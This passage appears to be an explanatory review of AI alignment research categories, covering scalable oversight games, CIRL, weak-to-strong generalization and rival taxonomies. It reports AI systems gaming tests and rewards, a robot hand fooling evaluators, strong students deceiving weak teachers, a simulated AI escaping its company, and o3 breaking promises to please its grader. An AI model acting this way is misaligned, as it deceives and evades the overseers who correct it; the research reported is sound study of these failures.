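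$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

An overseer has an even chance of winning against an opponent with the same rating, but only one chance in eleven against an opponent rated 400 points higher. Skill at a game does not rise at the same rate as general ability, so the researchers fitted curves relating each model's general ability to its skill as overseer and as opponent. They took their measure of general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers.

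They then used the curves to study oversight in stages, much as in iterated amplification. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the overseer of the next. Every stage must succeed, so the chance of success for $n$ stages is the product of the separate chances:

$$p_{\text{win}}(n) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} p_j$$

Three stages that each succeed 80% of the time succeed together 51% of the time. More stages can still help, because each has a smaller gap to cover. For an overall gap of 400 points in general ability, and with the best number of stages for each game, they estimated these rates:

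| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a secret killer among the players through discussion and votes | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after reading both | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

Debate appears to do far better than the other methods partly because a judge who picks a side at random succeeds half the time. The rates generally fall further as the gap grows, with debate levelling off near 50%. These figures are rough, because Engels and colleagues calculated them from fitted curves without running the chains of overseers, and used opponents that were prompted to misbehave. But success rates would also multiply across the stages of a real chain if those stages were independent. Iterated amplification has to overcome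 this problem, since it assumes that errors do not build up.

### Giving the system a reason to defer

Better judgment makes a system harder to reward by mistake, but the system still gains if it finds a way to fool the judge. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, tries to remove that incentive. It treats the person and the AI system as two players in one game who receive the same reward:

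$$r(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the person's and the system's actions, and $\theta$ stands for what the person wants. Only the person knows $\theta$. The system starts with a probability for each possible value of $\theta$ and revises these probabilities by watching the person and asking questions.

Suppose a pharmacy robot is about to replace a patient's usual tablets with a cheaper brand. It estimates a 70% chance that the pharmacist would value the switch at +10 and a 30% chance that she would value it at −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. If the robot lets her decide and she always decides correctly, she blocks the bad substitutions and the average rises to 7. Since the robot shares her standards, it does better by deferring to her.

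The robot would have no incentive to ask if it were certain that the substitution was good. If the pharmacist made the wrong decision with probability $q$, deferring would be worth $7 - 10q$, so it would be better than acting alone only if she were wrong less than 30% of the time.

In RLHF, the chatbot treats the reward model's score as its goal, so it can gain by misleading whoever supplies the judgments behind that score. Under CIRL, the robot's goal is to satisfy what the pharmacist wants, and it uses what she says as evidence of that. Misleading her would change what she says but not what she wants, so it would only make the robot's evidence less reliable.

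This makes CIRL the exception among the survey's scalable oversight methods, because it doesn't strengthen the judge or depend on evaluation being easier than doing the task. It also fits poorly with the rule that learning from feedback takes the input and the behaviour as given, because the robot's behaviour includes deciding when to ask for feedback. The survey includes it because it addresses the same failure as the other methods, but through the design of the AI being supervised.

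However, CIRL needs a good model of how people behave. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2020) objected to theories that assume the person always plays the best strategy, since real people won't. They asked how the system should respond to the way people are likely to act. A robot that mistakes a tired pharmacist's silence for approval will become confident in the wrong value of $\theta$ and stop asking.

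### Learning more than the supervisor knows

Iterated amplification, recursive reward modeling and debate assume that evaluating work is easier than doing it. The survey covers weak-to-strong generalization in a separate subsection, after scalable oversight, because it is meant for cases where that assumption fails. If a pharmacist cannot reliably tell a good treatment plan from a bad one even with good assistance, developers might have to train the system on her flawed judgments and hope that it learns the standard she was trying to apply.

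Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in December 2023, using a weak model in place of the human. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), which applies the design to reward models, describes its three parts. Researchers train a weak supervisor on correct labels, then train a strong student on the supervisor's labels, including its mistakes. They also train a copy of the strong model on correct labels to measure how well the student could have done. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the copy 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the copy.

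The students consistently did better than their supervisors, but usually fell well short of what they would have achieved with correct labels. When training included an added term that let the student stay confident when it disagreed with its supervisor, GPT-4 supervised by a model at about the level of GPT-2 came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks. Ordinary training on weak labels worked much less well for reward models, which is a problem for RLHF because it relies on them.

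The usual explanation is that the strong model already has the relevant knowledge from its original training. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the weak labels as drawing out this knowledge rather than teaching a new ability. This means that a student might also draw on its knowledge of the supervisor's habits and learn to reproduce the supervisor's errors. *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024) reports a study in which strong students sometimes deceived weak teachers on one objective to gain reward on another. Researchers can detect such failures in experiments because they have the correct labels, but nobody will have those labels for tasks beyond human judgment.

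The OpenAI paper came out after the survey's first two versions, so Ji and colleagues must have added the subsection in the third version or later. The survey separates weak-to-strong generalization from scalable oversight, but two other papers link them. *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* treats weak-to-strong methods as a route to scalable oversight and counts iterated amplification as an early example of them. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) combines the two by having the strong model help the weak teacher evaluate before the teacher's labels are used in training. At the pharmacy, the chatbot would help the pharmacist mark its treatment plans and then be trained on her marks, with the aim of learning more than she knew.

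## How other divisions of the field sort the same problems

In *AI Alignment*, Ji and colleagues present their two training categories as an improvement on an older pair, outer and inner alignment. Learning from feedback roughly corresponds to outer alignment (whether the training objective is right), and learning under distribution shift roughly corresponds to inner alignment (whether the trained system pursues that objective).

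They report two objections to the older pair. People use the terms to mean different things, and the researcher Alex Turner argues that the pair creates problems nobody needs to solve. Suppose the pharmacy's developers reward the chatbot for citing patient leaflets, hoping that it will get into the habit of checking facts. The reward does not express what they want, and they would be unhappy if the chatbot adopted citing leaflets as a goal, but the chatbot may still turn out well. A perfect objective and a system that faithfully pursues it may therefore not be the only route to good behaviour.

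Ji and colleagues wanted categories that match actual practices and point to specific lines of research. A developer who hears that a chatbot has an inner alignment problem may not know what to do next, whereas "learning under distribution shift" covers a list of methods to try, such as adversarial training. Assurance and governance also cover work that the older division into outer and inner alignment leaves out.

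A defender of the older pair could reply that a list of methods doesn't identify the cause of a failure. If the pharmacy's chatbot has learned to agree with customers instead of telling the truth, its goal is already wrong during training, before anyone sends it an unusual question. Inner alignment covers that fault from the start, while a category defined by changes in the input covers it only when the input changes. It may also be possible to resolve the ambiguity. According to the survey, some researchers have tied the pair to two specific causes, goal misspecification (the designers stated the wrong goal) and goal misgeneralization.

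### Three other schemes

The first scheme began at DeepMind with *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which introduced small test environments where the agent saw a reward while a hidden performance function measured what the designers wanted. The paper calls a failure a specification problem if the reward and the performance function differ, and a robustness problem if they agree and the agent still fails.

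Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, also at DeepMind, added a third area, assurance, in a blog post. Vika (2018) announced the post that September in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. *Safe Machine Learning*, the page for an ICLR workshop built around the scheme, describes specification as defining the system's purpose and robustness as designing the system to withstand disturbances. It describes assurance as monitoring, understanding and controlling the system before and during its operation. The page lists reward hacking under specification.

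In this scheme, learning from feedback is a remedy for specification problems. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which proposed recursive reward modeling, assumes that a system can learn users' intentions accurately enough to avoid these problems in practice.

Google DeepMind's later scheme starts from the ways AI could cause severe harm. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe four areas of risk:

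- Misuse: a user deliberately gets the system to cause harm.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm without knowing that it will.
- Structural risks: harm comes from interactions among many people, organizations or AI systems, and no single one is at fault.

They warn that these areas overlap and do not cover everything. They also use "knowingly" broadly enough to include a bias the model has learned as a kind of instinct.

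Shah and colleagues' plan for preventing misalignment is closer to the survey. Developers first use AI systems to help them make better judgments, which they call "amplified oversight", and then train the model on those judgments. "Robust training" is about choosing which tasks to judge so that the model also behaves well on the rest. This division between how to judge an answer and which questions to ask is nearly the same as the survey's. Shah and colleagues apply robust training to reward models as well as to the systems trained on them.

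Shah and colleagues differ from the survey on how to use monitoring results. In the survey's alignment cycle, the results of checks on a system are used in its next round of training. Shah and colleagues warn that training directly on a monitor's verdicts could teach the system to hide bad behaviour, so developers may want to keep some checks out of training.

The third scheme, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It divides research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems through monitoring and intervention. It orders the development research like an engineering project, from defining the system's purpose to building the system and verifying that it works as specified. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research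 Priorities* followed in August 2026.

Three familiar failures show how far the schemes agree. In the first, an assistant flatters its users because the people who rated its answers preferred agreement. In the second, a coding model exploits a flaw in its tests and passes them without doing the task. In the third, an agent is rewarded for collecting a coin in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved it, the agent often ran to the end and ignored the coin.

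Ji and colleagues classify CoinRun themselves, and the ICLR page classifies reward hacking. The other entries below apply each scheme's definitions.

| Scheme | Flattering assistant | Coding model that games tests | CoinRun agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The survey | Learning from feedback | Learning from feedback | Learning under distribution shift |
| Outer and inner alignment | Outer | Outer | Inner |
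| DeepMind, 2018 | Specification | Specification | Robustness |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Misalignment; amplified oversight | Misalignment; amplified oversight | Mistake or misalignment; robust training |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Defining the purpose | Defining the purpose | Building the system |

The CoinRun agent probably has no idea what its developers want, which makes its failure a mistake on an ordinary reading of "knowingly". On the broad reading it could be misalignment. (None of the three failures is severe enough to fall within the scope of Google DeepMind's paper, so that row only borrows its definitions.)

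All five schemes group the first two cases together and set CoinRun apart, at least in the remedy, so textbook examples give little reason to prefer one scheme over another. Placing a failure in the table also requires knowing how it came about. If careful raters had scored the assistant's answers, but every user in training happened to be right, the same flattery would belong in the last column.

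### Problems at the survey's own boundary

The survey discusses "optimizing for human thumbs-ups", its phrase for seeking approval by any means, in the chapter on distribution shift. In one of its examples, researchers used human judgments to train a robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to position itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the ball, which fooled the evaluators. They rewarded the wrong behaviour during training, with no change of input, so the example fits the survey's own definition of reward hacking.

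There is a case for the placement, because a system that seeks approval looks like one that does the job until evaluators start to make mistakes, for instance because the tasks have become too hard to judge. The survey counts this as a distribution shift, and its list of such shifts includes tasks that people cannot efficiently evaluate and rewards that a system can game. But scalable oversight addresses those same problems, and the survey puts it under learning from feedback. If the list is right, learning under distribution shift includes much of learning from feedback.

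The question of whose values to elicit also appears in two places. In their closing chapter, Ji and colleagues put it under backward alignment, which fits the cycle because deciding whether patients or pharmacists define a good answer is a way of setting requirements. Yet much of the discussion concerns who should supply the feedback. They object that RLHF often treats its evaluators as a single person. One alternative is to collect judgments from a representative sample of the world's population, though a third of it has no internet access. Their earlier introduction to learning from feedback lists the underrepresentation of some groups in feedback data among that category's problems. The pharmacy could recruit one panel of customers both to help set requirements and to supply feedback.

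The survey uses the older terms, outer and inner alignment, to explain what could go wrong with recursive reward modeling. Outer alignment here depends on whether the feedback is good enough to make the reward model accurate on the cases the system meets. Inner alignment depends on whether people can use transparency tools to prevent deceptive or disastrous behaviour in the reward model and the system. The survey roughly matches inner alignment to distribution shift, and transparency tools are a form of assurance, but it discusses both in the chapter on learning from feedback. The older terms are useful here because they distinguish two ways a single method can fail.

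Ji and colleagues also concede that reward hacking and goal misgeneralization can be hard to tell apart, because both can produce the same answer. Suppose a language model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless gives a detailed but harmful answer. If the evaluators in training would have scored that answer low, the model has misgeneralized. If they had incentives to favour whatever looked most helpful, they would have scored it highly, and the model has hacked its reward.

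A developer who still had the original reward model could run it on the new answer. A high score would suggest that the fault lay in the feedback, and a low score that it lay in generalization. This test would work for CoinRun, where running past the coin earns no reward. It would be less informative about a system that pursues high scores for their own sake, because that system would try to score well in new situations too.

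### Two experiments that cross the boundary

Anthropic's "Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL" (November 2025) examines what can follow from reward hacking, an ordinary feedback failure. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, outline the study's design in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Anthropic took models from pretraining through to reinforcement learning on coding tasks, using environments from its production training. Models that discovered how to hack the reward in those environments then showed misaligned behaviour on unrelated tasks. Golechha and colleagues report some of the same effect outside production training.

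The flawed reward falls under learning from feedback. It caused the later misbehaviour, which falls under distribution shift because it appeared on inputs unlike the coding tasks. A developer who looked only at the coding tasks would find the cause but miss the misbehaviour elsewhere. Looking only at the new situations might lead a developer to widen the training data and leave the faulty tests in place.

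In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what a model is aiming at. They define a grader as whatever process scores a model's outputs, and call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. When the grader rewards the right thing, such a model acts just like a well-meaning one.

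They got around this by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned, for example, that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and that users prefer single ones, and the other copy learned the reverse. Both then did the same tasks. The researchers compared how often each copy used a given feature:

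$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $R$ is the share of answers with feature $f$, such as double quotation marks. In the first term, the grader $G$ prefers the feature and the other party $D$ prefers the alternative. In the second term, their preferences are swapped. A positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader's preference over the other party's.

The documents have to state both parties' preferences because models otherwise infer the missing one. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership wanted that style too. With both preferences stated, the method correctly identified whom each of three test models had been trained to please.

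Højmark and colleagues then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor it would be honest and had to choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded completion and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, or the reverse.

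| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version usually did what it believed the grader wanted, even when the company that built it apparently wanted something else. Across 14 coding evaluations, its average tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while its behavior in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to hack rewards shifted toward the grader's preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The researchers limit their claims to the settings they tested, which mostly involved coding, and the strength of the trend in o3 varied across evaluations.

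Reward-seeking has been likened to the CoinRun failure, since both produce the right outputs for the wrong reasons. In CoinRun, developers can move the coin during training so that the agent loses reward for running past it. Varying the inputs this way may not work on a reward-seeker, because one that predicts the grader correctly will score well on the new inputs too. Better grading would improve its behaviour, but perhaps only when it expects to be graded. The standard remedy from either category could therefore leave its goal of seeking reward unchanged.

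The rule about fixed inputs doesn't settle where this problem belongs either, because both copies of the model did the same tasks but had learned different things about the grader. The distinction between outer and inner alignment is also ambiguous here. A reward-seeker counts as inner-aligned if the training objective is the reward, but as inner-misaligned if the objective is the behaviour that the reward was supposed to encourage. Ji and colleagues complained about this kind of ambiguity.

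Inoculation prompting, a partial remedy, crosses the boundary in the other direction. Developers tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. This changes only the instructions, not the scores, but Højmark and colleagues note that it can reduce the harm from rewarding the wrong behaviour, because the instructions are now closer to what the developers reward.

The survey allows for all these cases by presenting its categories as complementary parts of a cycle and describing the boundaries of alignment as often vague. On this view, a failure that begins in feedback and appears under new inputs would need work from both categories, and probably from assurance too, since Højmark and colleagues' method is a way of checking a model. This is a good defence of the categories as a way to organize research, but it gives less support to the claim that they resolve the ambiguity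 of outer and inner alignment, because anyone sorting failures still faces the same hard cases.

### Later use of the terms

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, took the terms "forward" and "backward" alignment from the survey but changed their meanings. They use "forward" for alignment before deployment and "backward" for alignment during or after it, which is close to the reading of "backward" that the survey tried to rule out. Fine-tuning a chatbot after release is therefore backward alignment for them, whereas the survey treats alignment training as forward. They add that the separation is often less strict in practice, for example when a system must keep learning as its environment changes.

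They also introduce a second division, which separates methods within learning from feedback. They put RLHF and DPO under empirical alignment, which relies on observed human behaviour. Their examples of prescriptive alignment, which relies on rules or principles stated in advance, include constitutional AI and the rule-based rewards used for DeepSeek-R1. They oppose empirical alignment before deployment because the people whose preferences developers observe may not represent everyone the system will affect, and collecting more data from the same kinds of people would not correct that bias.

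Gavin's 2023 index of active research agendas divides the same methods in yet another way. It groups RLHF, constitutional AI and DPO as ways of adjusting a model by optimizing its output, and puts scalable oversight under a separate heading, "Make AI solve it". The index dates from about the same time as the survey, so it is an alternative scheme and can't be used to judge whether the survey's terms caught on.

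Several later surveys use their own schemes. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) sorts methods by whether they act before, during or after text generation. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, follows the steps of preparing training data, from writing responses to evaluating them and turning the evaluations into preferences. *Video Generation Models* (2026) distinguishes implicit from explicit alignment. These surveys cover narrow subjects for which categories that extend to government regulation were hardly needed, so they are only weak evidence against the Peking University survey's terms.

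The broader documents are better evidence. Shah and colleagues cite the survey as one of several earlier reviews, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists the survey among the research frameworks it draws on. Both documents cover much of the same ground, but neither uses forward and backward alignment as its main division.
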